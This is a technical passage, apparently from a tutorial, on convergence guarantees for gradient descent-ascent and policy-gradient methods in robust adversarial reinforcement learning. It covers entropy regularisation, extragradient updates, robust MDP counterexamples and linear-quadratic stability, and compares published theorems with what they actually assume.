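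The two-by-two game from the section on entropy behaves similarly, although its equilibrium is not an even split. If the players adjust their probabilities directly, simultaneous updates are stable near the regularised equilibrium for step sizes up to about 0.16 at $\tau=1$ and 0.025 at $\tau=0.1$. Alternating updates raise the limit at $\tau=0.1$ to about 0.31.

These calculations explain how cycles arise and why entropy can stop them, but they don't prove convergence in a Markov game. The damping in $f_\tau$ is equally strong everywhere, whereas with softmax policies it almost disappears when a policy is nearly deterministic. In a Markov game, the strength of the interaction between the players also depends on which states they visit, and entropy usually moves the equilibrium, which stays at zero in $f_\tau$ for every $\tau$. Plain descent-ascent doesn't cycle in every game. It works if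 each player has an action that is best whatever the opponent does, because each player's gradient then always points towards that action.

The calculations also ignore noise. If the two gradient estimates have a combined variance of $s^2$, simultaneous updates on $f_\tau$ end up at an average squared distance of

$$\frac{\eta s^2}{2\tau-\eta(1+\tau^2)}$$

from the equilibrium. With $\tau=0.1$, the typical distance is about $s$ at $\eta=0.1$ and $0.23s$ at $\eta=0.01$. The smaller step needs about 730 iterations to halve the initial distance, instead of 139. A low temperature therefore makes training both slower and noisier.

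### A faster adversary

If the adversary takes much larger steps than the protagonist, it stays close to its best response, so the protagonist approximately follows the gradient of the robust objective $\Phi$, as it would in a nested loop.

A larger adversary step helps only if the adversary's objective is curved. On $f=xy$, which has no curvature, alternating updates fail to converge for any pair of step sizes. Adding a penalty for the adversary alone gives the game $xy+\frac\tau2y^2$. The adversary's best response is then $y=-x/\tau$, which it reaches in a single step of size $1/\tau$. The protagonist then climbs $\Phi(x)=-x^2/(2\tau)$, and a step of size $\tau/2$ halves its distance from the optimum. At $\tau=0.1$ the two step sizes are 10 and 0.05. With sampled gradients, though, a step size of 10 also multiplies the adversary's gradient noise by 10.

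In *Regularized Gradient Descent Ascent for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, Zeng, Doan and Romberg (2022) prove that this approach works in Markov games with equal positive temperatures. They use alternating updates, exact gradients and a softmax policy with one parameter per state and action. With a fixed temperature, the final policies converge at a linear rate to the quantal response equilibrium.

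The proof relies on a form of the PL condition whose constant shrinks with the square of the smallest action probability. To keep that probability away from zero, Zeng and colleagues assume that the equilibrium policies give every action a probability of at least $c$ at every temperature. They also assume that the initial error is at most a constant times $\tau$, which keeps the policies close enough to equilibrium from the start. Uniform initial policies satisfy this second assumption if the temperature is high enough.

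The constants are extreme. For example, with two equally likely starting states, two actions per player, $\gamma=0.9$, $\tau=0.1$ and $c=0.3$, the initial error must be at most about 0.0001, although returns can reach 10. The largest allowed step sizes are about $3.5\times10^{-5}$ for the adversary and $2\times10^{-21}$ for the protagonist. At these step sizes, the error bound falls by a factor of $e$, about 2.7, every $10^{26}$ iterations.

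The assumption about $c$ also excludes many robust training problems. In the fork from the section on adversary models, a robust protagonist takes the long path every time, so the probability of the short path approaches zero as the temperature falls. Zeng and colleagues call the assumption restrictive and suspect that their proof needs it but their method does not. Their method converged in a small simulated game with a deterministic equilibrium, but so did plain descent-ascent.

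#### Sampled gradients

Kalogiannis and Farina (2025), in *Policy Gradient Methods Converge Globally in Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games*, study finite game trees in which players may not see everything but remember all that they have seen and done. They estimate gradients with REINFORCE, and one player again learns faster than the other. They prove that the final policies reach an approximate Nash equilibrium after a number of iterations and trajectories polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ and the size of the game.

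The result covers direct and softmax parameters, and natural gradients with softmax policies. Each case requires regularisation and a minimum probability for every action. The players must also explore deliberately. At the start of some games, a player picks one of its possible decision points at random and plays the actions that lead towards it.

This setting includes corrupted observations in episodes of fixed length, which most theorems for Markov games exclude. The number of possible histories is again the obstacle. Ten possible observations per step give $10^{10}$ observation sequences after ten steps.

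### Lowering the temperature during training

To reach an equilibrium of the original game instead of the regularised one, Zeng and colleagues reduce the temperature in one of two ways.

The first lowers the temperature in stages and runs descent-ascent at a constant temperature within each stage. The number of stages grows only as $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, and the total number of gradient updates grows as $\varepsilon^{-3}$. But consecutive stages must have very similar temperatures, so that the final policies of one stage are a valid starting point for the next. In the two-state example, each stage lowers the temperature by about 0.004%, so a tenfold reduction takes about 53,000 stages.

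The second lowers it at every iteration $k$:

$$\tau_k\propto k^{-1/3},\qquad\eta_k\propto k^{-2/3},\qquad\beta_k=\text{constant}.$$

The exponents follow from the fixed-temperature theorem. The protagonist's step $\eta$ must shrink as $\tau^2$ so that the adversary can keep up. The fraction of the error removed per iteration is proportional to $\eta\tau$, and so to $\tau^3$. The allowed error is proportional to $\tau_k$ and falls by a fraction of about $1/(3k)$ per iteration, so $\tau_k^3$ cannot shrink faster than $1/k$. The final policies have an error of order $k^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes eight times as many iterations. Zeng and colleagues estimate that the earlier analysis by Daskalakis and colleagues, which does not use entropy, would give a rate worse than $k^{-1/10.5}$, at which halving the error would take more than 1,400 times as many iterations.

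The theorem bounds how far the protagonist's worst-case return is from optimal and how far the adversary is from its best response to the current protagonist. It does not directly bound how much the protagonist could gain against the final adversary, so the convergence guarantee is one-sided. This is enough for robust training, since only the protagonist is deployed.

In a simulation with two states and two actions per player, Zeng and colleagues used constant step sizes of 0.001 for the protagonist and 0.01 for the adversary, with temperature $\tau_k=(k+1)^{-1/3}$. The policies oscillated at first, then converged smoothly after about 10,000 of 50,000 iterations. Without entropy, the final policies did not converge. The average of the policies across iterations converged, but more slowly than the final policies with a falling temperature. These step sizes are far larger than those in the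 theorem, so the simulation is better evidence for the method than for the predicted rate.

### Extragradient and optimistic updates

Another remedy is to predict the opponent's next move. The extragradient method first takes a trial step, then returns to the starting point and takes the real step using the gradients at the trial point. On $f=xy$ the two stages are

$$\bar x=x+\eta y,\quad\bar y=y-\eta x,\qquad\text{then}\qquad x'=x+\eta\bar y,\quad y'=y-\eta\bar x.$$

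Substituting the first stage into the second gives $x'=(1-\eta^2)x+\eta y$ and $y'=(1-\eta^2)y-\eta x$. These are the damped updates with $\tau=\eta$, so the trial step damps the cycle as a temperature of $\eta$ would, but without changing the game. The distance shrinks whenever $\eta<1$, and at $\eta=0.7$ it falls by about 13% per iteration.

Extragradient needs two gradient evaluations per iteration, while optimistic updates need only one because they reuse the gradient from the previous prediction to make the next prediction.

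Cen and colleagues' 2021 paper combines both methods with entropy in one-shot games. If $q(a)$ is the payoff of the protagonist's action $a$ against a given adversary, one update sets

$$\pi_{t+1}(a)\propto\pi_t(a)^{1-\eta\tau}\exp\big(\eta\,q(a)\big).$$

This update multiplies the old log-probabilities by $1-\eta\tau$ and adds $\eta q(a)$, the same pattern as in the damped game. The adversary uses the same rule with $-q$. If each player knew the opponent's next policy, the total KL divergence from equilibrium would shrink by a factor of $1-\eta\tau$ per iteration. The extragradient version predicts that policy with a trial update against the opponent's current policy. The optimistic version makes the trial update against the opponent's previous prediction. Both achieve the same factor if the step size is small enough.

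For the two-by-two game at $\tau=0.1$, the step-size limits are $\eta=0.164$ for extragradient and $0.083$ for optimistic updates. At these limits, reducing the KL bound by a factor of 100 takes 279 extragradient iterations or 551 optimistic ones. Extragradient evaluates the gradient twice per iteration and the optimistic method once, so they need about the same number of evaluations (558 and 551). The number of iterations grows as $1/\tau$, compared with $1/\tau^2$ for simultaneous descent-ascent on $f_\tau$.

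#### From one-shot games to Markov games

In a Markov game, the payoff of an action includes the value of later states, which changes as the players learn. The 2021 method for Markov games deals with this by using a nested loop that solves a one-shot game in every state before updating the values.

Cen, Chi and colleagues (2022), in *Faster Last-iterate Convergence of Policy Optimization in Zero-Sum Markov Games*, turned it into a single loop. Every iteration makes one optimistic policy update in each state and then moves the value estimates slightly towards their new targets:

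$$V_{t+1}(s)=(1-\eta\tau)V_t(s)+\eta\tau\,\widehat V_{t+1}(s).$$

Here $\widehat V_{t+1}(s)$ is the value computed from the latest predicted policies, including both entropy bonuses. Because the values change slowly, the game in each state stays nearly constant.

The final policies converge linearly to the quantal response equilibrium, taking on the order of $\frac{|\mathcal S|}{(1-\gamma)^4\tau}\log\frac1\varepsilon$ iterations, up to logarithmic factors. Setting the temperature $\tau$ proportional to $\varepsilon$ gives an approximate Nash equilibrium in about $|\mathcal S|/((1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon)$ iterations. Both players use the same step size, and the guarantee bounds the full duality gap.

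For the two-state game with $\gamma=0.9$ and $\tau=0.1$, the largest allowed step size is $1.6\times10^{-8}$, and the bound falls by a factor of $e$ every 26 billion iterations. That is far fewer than $10^{26}$, but the result is still useless for setting a step size. For episodes of length $H$, the corresponding theorem allows step sizes up to $1/(8H)$, or 0.0125 when $H=10$, if the policies can depend on the time step.

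Both theorems require a table of states and actions, exact averages over the opponent's actions and known transition probabilities. Each player also needs the entropy of the other's current policy, which is easy to provide in robust training because one program controls both players. Cen and colleagues leave sampled data and function approximation to future work.

The same paper cites a result by Sokota and colleagues that, in one-shot games, the final policies converge linearly with regularisation and no prediction, but under a stricter limit on the step size. The damped game has the same trade-off.

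### A smoothed surrogate objective

Entropy pulls the players towards uniform policies and so moves the equilibrium. An alternative is to pull each player towards a moving average of its own past policies. Lin, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *A Single-Loop Robust Policy Gradient Method for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, do this for an adversary that chooses the transition kernel $p$. With the protagonist maximising, their surrogate objective is

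$$\chi=J(\pi,p)+\tfrac12\Big(r_2\|p-\bar p\|^2-r_1\|\pi-\bar\pi\|^2\Big).$$

The weights $r_1$ and $r_2$ are large enough to make $\chi$ concave in $\pi$ and convex in $p$. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Move $\pi$ up the gradient of $\chi$ and project it back onto the set of valid policies.
2. Move $p$ down the gradient at the new $\pi$ and project it back onto the ambiguity set.
3. Move the average $\bar\pi$ a small fraction of the way towards $\pi$.
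4. Move $\bar p$ a small fraction of the way towards $p$.

On $f=xy$ with both weights equal to 1, suppose the averages are at $(1,0)$. The surrogate game's equilibrium is then at $(0.5,-0.5)$, which is 29% closer to the origin than the averages are. As the averages move towards that point, the surrogate equilibrium also moves closer to the origin. The penalties vanish once the policies and their averages agree, so they don't change the final solution.

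Lin and colleagues prove that within $O(\varepsilon^{-4})$ iterations, some averaged policy $\bar\pi_k$ comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best worst-case value. The result assumes exact gradients, policies parameterised directly by their action probabilities, and a convex ambiguity set that is rectangular by state. This policy may not be the last one, and finding it requires evaluating many candidates against their worst-case kernels, which brings back some of the work that the single loop avoided.

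They also argue that progress is faster far from the optimum. Their bound for getting within a distance $\delta$ of a set of nearly optimal policies is of order $\varepsilon^{-4}e^{-4\delta}$. The exponent should be $-4\delta/C$, where $C$ is a constant from their growth condition that the printed bound omits, so the speed-up is small if $C$ is large.

Lin and colleagues compare their single-loop method with the nested algorithm by Wang and colleagues on an inventory problem and on randomly generated MDPs with 5 or 10 states. They report that the single loop converges faster and more stably. In the random MDPs, each method was limited to 500 or 1,000 updates in total across both players. The nested method's inner loop could run for up to 200 updates, and if it always did, the protagonist would be updated only about five times in a run of 1,000. Lin and colleagues also tuned two extra parameters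 for their own method. The comparison shows that long inner loops are wasteful early in training, but is less informative about a nested method with a shorter inner loop.

### Combining KL and entropy regularisation

A policy update can also include a penalty for moving away from the previous policy, in addition to the entropy bonus. In a single state, suppose the protagonist maximises

$$\sum_a\pi(a)q(a)+\tau\mathcal H(\pi)-\frac1\eta\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t).$$

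Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(a)\propto\Big(\pi_t(a)\,e^{\eta q(a)}\Big)^{1/(1+\eta\tau)}.$$

Under the same pattern, each simultaneous step on $f=xy$ multiplies the distance from equilibrium by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}/(1+\eta\tau)$. Without entropy ($\tau=0$), the players spiral outwards exactly as in the original game. The KL penalty slows the players down, but only the entropy bonus pulls them inwards. At $\tau=0.1$ the largest stable step is about 0.202, almost the same as before.

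*Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Ota, Osa and colleagues, 2026) analyses this combination in two-player zero-sum games. It reports new convergence guarantees for one-shot games and games of finite length, but not for discounted games without a fixed end. Ota and colleagues also built a model-free agent that learned more efficiently than existing methods on Animal Shogi, Gardner Chess, Go, Hex and Othello. They report that it can match search-based methods with less computation, even though it uses no look-ahead search during training.

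The board-game results are good evidence that the update works with sampled data at scale, but weaker evidence about cycling in robust training. Players in these games take turns and see the whole board, so an optimal deterministic policy exists. A robot and an adversary that push at the same time may both need to randomise, as in matching pennies.

### The methods side by side

All rates below ignore logarithmic factors, except where the logarithm is the main term. A dash means the paper's abstract does not specify the entry.

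| Method | Game | Gradients | Parameters | What converges | Iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues, fixed $\tau$ | Discounted Markov | Exact | Softmax table | Final policies, to the quantal response equilibrium | $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ |
| Zeng and colleagues, falling $\tau$ | Discounted Markov | Exact | Softmax table | Final protagonist, to its Nash value | $\varepsilon^{-3}$ |
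| Cen and colleagues, 2021 | One-shot (nested for Markov games) | Exact | Action probabilities | Final policies, to the quantal response or Nash equilibrium | $\tau^{-1}\log(1/\varepsilon)$ or $\varepsilon^{-1}$ |
| Cen and colleagues, 2022 | Discounted or fixed-length Markov | Exact, known model | Action probabilities | Final policies, to the quantal response or Nash equilibrium | $\tau^{-1}\log(1/\varepsilon)$ or $\varepsilon^{-1}$ |
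| Lin and colleagues | Robust MDP | Exact | Action probabilities | One of the averaged policies, to the robust optimum | $\varepsilon^{-4}$ |
| Kalogiannis and Farina | Finite game tree | Sampled | Action probabilities or softmax table | Final policies, to an approximate Nash equilibrium | Polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ |
| Ota and colleagues | One-shot or finite-length | – | – | Regularised policy updates | – |

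### When to use a single loop

The theory does not show that single loops need fewer iterations than nested ones. To reach an approximate Nash equilibrium, Cen and colleagues' nested method has an iteration bound of order $1/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon)$, counting both loops. The bound for the 2022 single loop is larger by a factor of $|\mathcal S|/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 1,000 for ten states and $\gamma=0.9$. The single loop is simpler, though, and updates the protagonist in every iteration.

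The choice depends mainly on whether the adversary can stay close to its best response as the protagonist changes. In the two-by-two game at $\tau_a=1$, moving the protagonist's probability by 0.01 near equilibrium moves the adversary's best response by about 0.013, a change the adversary can follow with one gradient step. At $\tau_a=0.1$ the best response moves by about 0.13, and the adversary soon lags behind it unless the protagonist takes much smaller steps.

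A single loop is therefore preferable when simulation is expensive, the adversary's temperature is moderate and small protagonist updates change the best response only slightly. A nested loop is safer when the temperature must be very low, when the best response can switch suddenly, or when the adversary often gets stuck at a poor policy. A nested loop also gives a more reliable estimate of the protagonist's worst case during training.

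A middle course is to start with alternating updates and a larger step size for the adversary, which requires no extra simulation. If the adversary's gradient is too noisy for a larger step, two to five adversary updates per protagonist update may work better. The frozen-protagonist test from the previous section shows whether this is enough.

If the returns keep oscillating, halving both step sizes helps to identify the cause. On $f=xy$ with step size $\eta$, each cycle takes about $2\pi/\eta$ iterations, so halving the step sizes doubles its length. If the oscillations in training also become twice as long, more damping or a predictive update is likely to help more than a larger batch.

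## Checking whether a convergence guarantee applies

Each theorem in the last two sections covers one kind of game, one update rule and one class of policies. Checking a claim that one of these theorems applies means comparing the theorem's assumptions with which rewards the training program computed, how it sampled actions and where it started its trajectories.

The first check is whether the guarantee covers the game being trained. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) trains a driving agent against a generator of adversarial trajectories and proves convergence to a Nash equilibrium. The proof is for an idealised, regularised version of the game, in which alternating soft updates shrink the error each time. It does not by itself cover neural networks that approximate those updates from samples.

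### Bounded rewards

The variance and smoothness bounds in earlier sections all assume rewards between $-R$ and $R$. Whether this holds depends mainly on the environment, but also on the policy if there is an entropy bonus. Entropy is bounded when there are finitely many actions, but the entropy of a Gaussian policy has no upper or lower limit because it grows with the logarithm of the standard deviation.

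Rewards for simulated robots often include a penalty proportional to squared torque or squared distance, which is unbounded unless the simulator limits that quantity. Logging the largest reward magnitude in each batch shows whether it keeps growing. Clipping rewards enforces a bound but changes the game. If penalties are clipped at 10, a fall with an original penalty of 1,000 is treated the same as a stumble with a penalty of 10. Many programs also divide rewards by a running estimate of their spread, which changes $J$ during training, whereas the theorems assume a fixed $J$.

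### Bounded and Lipschitz scores

Bounded scores limit the size of the gradient estimates. Lipschitz scores help make $J$ smooth, and the degree of smoothness determines the safe step size. Tabular softmax policies satisfy both conditions. A softmax over network outputs also has bounded scores if the gradients of those outputs are bounded, which generally requires a limit on the weights.

Gaussian policies are the usual choice for continuous actions. With mean $\theta^\top\varphi(s)$, where $\varphi(s)$ is a vector of features, and a fixed standard deviation $\sigma$, the score is

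$$\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=\frac{(a-\theta^\top\varphi(s))\,\varphi(s)}{\sigma^2}.$$

The score of a Gaussian policy grows with the distance between the action and the mean. It has no bound, because a Gaussian can produce any action. *On the Hidden Biases of Policy Mirror Ascent in Continuous Action Spaces* (2022) points out that most convergence results nevertheless assume a bounded score. The Lipschitz condition, however, holds for bounded features, as *Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods* (2023) confirms, with constant $\|\varphi\|^2/\sigma^2$.

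*Multilinear Tensor Low-Rank Approximation for Policy-Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) verifies both conditions for Gaussian policies by assuming that actions and parameters are bounded. To satisfy the assumption on actions, the policy has to sample from a truncated distribution and use that distribution's density to compute the score. For a Gaussian truncated to $[-1,1]$, the norm of the score is at most $2\|\varphi\|/\sigma^2$. Clipping the action inside the simulator or squashing it with tanh is not enough, because the score still depends on the original Gaussian draw.

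Often a bound on the mean squared score is enough, and for the untruncated Gaussian the mean squared score is $\|\varphi\|^2/\sigma^2$. *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* shows that such policies have a smooth objective and bounded gradient variance despite their unbounded scores. *Convergence and Optimality of Policy Gradient Methods in Weakly Smooth Settings* (Zhang, Erdogdu and Garg, 2022) proves convergence to a stationary point from a bounded mean square and a weaker smoothness condition, if the state distribution also converges at a uniform rate. A learned $\sigma$ needs a lower limit, since the variance bound in *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (2024) also grows as $1/\sigma^2$.

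Computing the scores of more and more sampled actions can indicate which condition is plausible, though samples can only cast doubt on a bound, not prove it. For a Gaussian, the mean square settles down while the maximum keeps rising. The largest of a thousand standard normal draws is typically about 3.2, and the largest of a million is about 4.9.

### Bounded variance, assumed or proven

The variance of the gradient estimate determines the batch size. Some papers assume a bound on this variance. *Sample Efficient Policy Gradient Methods with Recursive Variance Reduction* (2019) assumes that it is at most a constant $\xi^2$ for every policy, in addition to bounding the scores. *An Improved Convergence Analysis of Stochastic Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient* (2019) makes the same assumption and remarks that it is easy to verify for Gaussian policies with REINFORCE.

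In *Sample Complexity of Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient*, Paczolay, Papini and colleagues (2026) prove a bound on the gradient variance. For GPOMDP with random stopping and bounded rewards, the bound is $8c^2R^2/(1-\gamma)^3$ per trajectory, where $c^2$ is an upper bound on the mean squared score. It has the same form as the earlier bound for random stopping, and it covers tabular softmax policies as well as Gaussian policies with a fixed $\sigma$ and bounded features. When a theorem only assumes bounded variance, the auditor has to supply a similar proof. Measuring the variance during training is not enough, because the theorem needs a bound at every parameter setting that training might reach.

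Recursive variance reduction usually adds another assumption, that importance weights have bounded variance. Paczolay and colleagues show how this fails for a one-step problem and a Gaussian with a learned standard deviation. If the data come from the new policy and the weight corrects towards the old one, the variance of the weight is

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{new}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{old}}\sqrt{2\sigma_{\text{new}}^2-\sigma_{\text{old}}^2}}-1,$$

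and it is infinite once $\sigma_{\text{old}}\ge\sqrt2\,\sigma_{\text{new}}$. An update that cuts the standard deviation by 29% is enough. A 9% cut gives a variance of only 0.023 for one step, but about 8.5 over 100 steps.

DEF-PG draws each trajectory from the old or the new policy with equal probability, so no importance weight exceeds 2. It keeps the faster rate of recursive variance reduction without the assumption on the weights. But the proof requires uniformly bounded scores, which again rules out ordinary Gaussian policies.

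### Starting states that cover the whole game

Gradient dominance requires every state to have a positive starting probability, because the gradient contains no information about states that training never visits. In the usual bound for tabular policies, the distance from the optimum is at most

$$D=\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\min_s\rho(s)}$$

times the largest available first-order improvement.

No policy class can guarantee coverage, and the condition fails for a robot that always starts upright. Starting some trajectories in other states fixes this. *Understanding the Complexity Gains of Single-Task RL with a Curriculum* (2022) draws some starting states from those an earlier policy visited and the rest from a broad distribution. If half the starts are spread evenly over ten states, each state has a starting probability of at least 0.05. At $\gamma=0.9$, this gives $D=200$.

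Changing the starting distribution also changes the objective. Training a tabular policy can still find the best action in each state, but a small network may end up performing worse in common states and better in rare ones. In continuous state spaces, single states have probability zero, so theorems instead use conditions that compare the training distribution with the states that good policies visit. A practical check is to record the states that a strong adversary pushes the protagonist into, then start new trajectories from them.

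### Action probabilities bounded away from zero

Softmax gradients vanish as a policy becomes deterministic, so proofs of fast convergence need a positive lower bound on the action probabilities. A tabular softmax policy keeps every probability positive, but no single positive bound holds for all parameters. A Gaussian density on an unbounded action space has no positive lower bound.

Entropy gives a lower bound on action probabilities at the regularised equilibrium, but the bound is often tiny. If two actions differ in value by 2 and $\tau=0.1$, the worse one has a probability of about $2\times10^{-9}$. The bound also has to hold throughout training. *Beyond Stationarity* (2023) shows that exact gradients keep the probability of the optimal action away from zero for a single agent with a softmax policy. With sampled gradients, the proof guarantees this only while the parameters stay close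 to the path that exact gradients would have taken.

A program can enforce a minimum action probability by mixing in uniform exploration or by limiting the softmax inputs. With ten actions and inputs between $-3$ and 3, no probability falls below about 0.00028. Either restriction may exclude the original equilibrium, in which case the theorem describes the best restricted policy.

### A unique response from the adversary

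The gradient of $\Phi$ is well defined if the adversary's best response is unique, and an entropy bonus guarantees uniqueness for tabular policies (see the nested-loop section). Some theorems also assume strong convexity in the adversary's parameters to limit how fast the best response changes. This is a much stronger requirement, and an entropy bonus does not guarantee it. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) assume local strong convexity in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, but acknowledge that it may not strictly hold for deep networks.

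For continuous actions, entropy regularisation may not make the adversary's best response unique if its policy has to be Gaussian. If strong pushes to the left and right do equal damage, the best regularised response among all distributions has two peaks. A Gaussian can cover only one of them well, so there can be two equally good Gaussian adversaries.

One can test whether the adversary's response is unique by training several adversaries from different starting parameters against the same frozen protagonist. If they do equal damage but give the protagonist clearly different gradients, the response is not unique.

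### When gradient dominance fails in robust MDPs

Wang and colleagues' global convergence theorem, described in the nested-loop section, is stated for any compact ambiguity set. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) shows that the theorem does not hold for every such set. The error concerns subgradient dominance, the version of gradient dominance for functions with kinks. At a kink, a subgradient is any weighted average of the gradients under the different worst-case models.

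The counterexample has three states, two actions, $\gamma=0.9$ and only two possible transition kernels. Every state has a positive starting probability, and the objective is to minimise the worst-case cost. Always choosing $a_2$ has a worst-case cost of 0.505, and every small change to that policy increases it, even though always choosing $a_1$ has a worst-case cost of 0.1.

The following transitions reproduce these numbers. Under the first kernel, action $a_2$ moves the agent from state 1 to a third state, which has a cost of 1, but in state 2 it leaves the agent where it is. Action $a_1$ keeps the agent in state 1 and moves it from state 2 to state 1. From the third state, the agent moves to state 2. The second kernel swaps the roles of states 1 and 2.

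A policy that occasionally plays $a_1$ instead of $a_2$ will sometimes leave the safe state for the dangerous one, and can then incur the cost repeatedly. If it plays $a_1$ 10% of the time in both states, the worst-case cost rises to 1.11. The cost is 1.94 at 50% and 0.81 at 90%, and it approaches 0.1 only near 100%. Playing $a_1$ in just one state doesn't help, because the adversary can choose the kernel under which that state is the safe one. Kitamura and colleagues prove that projected subgradient descent with a small enough step size $\eta$ stays within $3\eta$ of the bad policy if it starts there.

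This matters when training against the worst of several fixed simulators, such as one with a light robot and one with a heavy robot. Adding entropy to the choice of simulator smooths the kink but may not remove the bad local optimum. The adversary's response is then a unique mixture of kernels rather than a unique kernel.

Other algorithms cannot solve the general problem efficiently either, unless P = NP. With finitely many kernels and costs between 0 and 1 per step, Kitamura and colleagues prove that finding a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum is NP-hard for any

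$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma^3}{2(1-\gamma)}.$$

At $\gamma=0.9$ this is about 3.6, when total costs range from 0 to 10. A policy's worst-case cost and its subgradients are easy to compute here, but the problem can still be NP-hard even when the adversary chooses transitions separately for each state and action, if it also picks one of several cost functions for the whole game. Deciding whether any policy can satisfy several robust constraints at once is also NP-hard.

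Kitamura and colleagues restore dominance under either of two conditions, with full coverage of the starting states and the constant $D$ given above:

- Each policy has a unique worst-case transition kernel. This holds if only the costs are uncertain, or if a regulariser makes the worst-case model unique.
- One worst-case model gives every state and action at least as high a cost-to-go as any other worst-case model does. This holds for $(s,a)$-rectangular sets and for $r$-rectangular sets, in which the adversary independently chooses a few factors that combine to give all the transitions.

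The first condition also covers an adversary policy with a positive temperature and a finite table of states and actions, because the adversary then has a unique best response, which determines a single kernel. Under either condition, projected subgradient descent produces at least one policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum after on the order of $\varepsilon^{-4}$ updates. The constant includes a factor of $(1-\gamma)^{-18}$, which equals $10^{18}$ at $\gamma=0.9$.

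Kitamura and colleagues conjecture that gradient dominance holds for $s$-rectangular sets, but the question is still open. A claim that policy gradients find the global optimum for such a set therefore needs a proof that does not rely on the refuted result. Dynamic programming, however, already solves these problems efficiently.

### Unbounded costs: the linear-quadratic case

In control problems with unbounded costs, training can fail even if every stationary point is an equilibrium. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, study a linear system with state $x_t$, control $u_t$ and disturbance $w_t$:

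$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+Cw_t.$$

The protagonist minimises and the adversary maximises the undiscounted total of

$$x_t^\top Qx_t+u_t^\top R^uu_t-w_t^\top R^ww_t.$$

The last term penalises the adversary for large disturbances. Both players use linear policies, $u_t=-Kx_t$ and $w_t=-Lx_t$. A protagonist policy $K$ is stabilising if the state shrinks to zero when there is no disturbance.

The one-dimensional example has $A=2.7$, $B=-0.45$, $C=-0.15$, $Q=R^u=1$ and $R^w=2.0736$. Without a disturbance, each step multiplies the state by $2.7+0.45K$, so the system is stable when $K$ is between about $-8.22$ and $-3.78$. The equilibrium is at $K=-5.50$ and $L=0.88$.

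#### How alternating training destabilises the system

If training starts at $K=-4.6$, the worst-case cost is infinite, even though the state shrinks by 37% per step without a disturbance. The adversary can make the state shrink arbitrarily slowly while incurring a penalty smaller than the damage it causes, so training the adversary makes the system unstable.

A better initial policy doesn't solve the problem if the players then alternate greedily, each training for a long time against a frozen opponent. At $K=-6.6$ the adversary has a finite best response, $L=-2.56$. If the protagonist now trains against this fixed adversary, its cost per step is

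$$(1+K^2-R^wL^2)\,x_t^2\approx(K^2-12.6)\,x_t^2.$$

For $K$ between about $-3.5$ and $3.5$, this is negative. The adversary's transfers to the protagonist grow with the state, so the protagonist benefits from keeping the state large. Its total cost falls without limit as $K$ approaches $-2.92$. Without the adversary, the policy with $K = -2.92$ makes the state grow by 38% per step. Pinto and colleagues' alternating scheme can therefore turn a robust policy into an unstable one.

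#### Robustly stabilising policies

Zhang, Hu and Başar require the initial policy to be robustly stabilising. The policy must stabilise the system without a disturbance, and the adversary's problem must have a finite solution with some margin. An equivalent test uses the $H_\infty$ norm, which measures how strongly the system can amplify a disturbance at its most sensitive frequency. After weighting the signals by the cost matrices, this norm has to be below 1. In the one-dimensional example, it equals

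$$\frac{|C|}{\sqrt{R^w}}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{Q+R^uK^2}}{1-|A-BK|}.$$

The norm is 1.33 at $K=-4.6$, 0.95 at $K=-6.6$ and 0.75 at the equilibrium. The robustly stabilising policies have $K$ between about $-6.66$ and $-4.95$, a much narrower range than that of the stabilising policies.

If a stabilising policy fails the test, one can try to lower its norm with gradient steps before adversarial training. Zhang, Hu and Başar did this from $K=-4.6$, using finite differences to estimate the gradient. Once the norm fell below 1, alternating single updates converged quickly to the equilibrium.

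#### What the double loop guarantees

The double-loop method finds the adversary's best response to the current $K$, takes one natural-gradient step for the protagonist, and then retrains the adversary, so the protagonist cannot exploit an outdated adversary for long. If the initial policy is robustly stabilising and the protagonist's step size is small enough, every later policy is robustly stabilising too, and $K$ converges to the equilibrium. The error falls at least as fast as a constant divided by the number of protagonist updates. The inner loop, which trains the adversary, converges at a linear rate.

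In the example, the largest allowed step size from $K=-6.6$ is about 0.018, and one step of that size moves the protagonist to $-5.78$. The theorem assumes exact gradients and exact best responses. In simulations started from robustly stabilising policies, single-loop updates also worked in most cases, but some runs with several adversary updates per protagonist update failed.

Sampling noise can also push a gradient step out of the robust region with little warning, because the worst-case cost jumps from a finite value to infinity at the boundary. For an initial state of 1, the cost is about 54 at $K=-6.6$ and only 65 near the boundary at $-6.66$. For games of fixed length, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) prove in *Derivative-Free Policy Optimization for Linear Risk-Sensitive and Robust Control Design* that a policy-gradient method using only sampled trajectories keeps a margin of robustness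 during training and reaches the equilibrium with a finite number of samples.

These results don't transfer directly to a neural network controlling a nonlinear robot, or to an adversary with a capped force. In these cases, one can still freeze the initial protagonist, train an adversary at the full budget and check whether the robot loses control. If it does, starting training with a smaller budget is safer.

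### Four meanings of convergence

Even when all the assumptions hold, "the method converges" can refer to several different results. The two-by-two game from the section on entropy illustrates the differences. The protagonist plays its first action with probability $x$, and the adversary plays its first with probability $y$. The highest expected payoff the protagonist can guarantee is 1/3, at $x=1/3$.

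| Conclusion | Example | Protagonist's guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary point of $J$ | $x=1$, with a softmax adversary stuck near $y=1$ | −1 |
| Stationary point of $\Phi$ | A softmax protagonist stuck near $x=1$, with a fully trained adversary | −1 |
| Equilibrium of the regularised game | $x=0.466$ and $y=0.311$ at $\tau=1$ | 0.068 |
| Robust policy in the deployed environment | $x=1/3$, if the real disturbances match the game | 0.333 |

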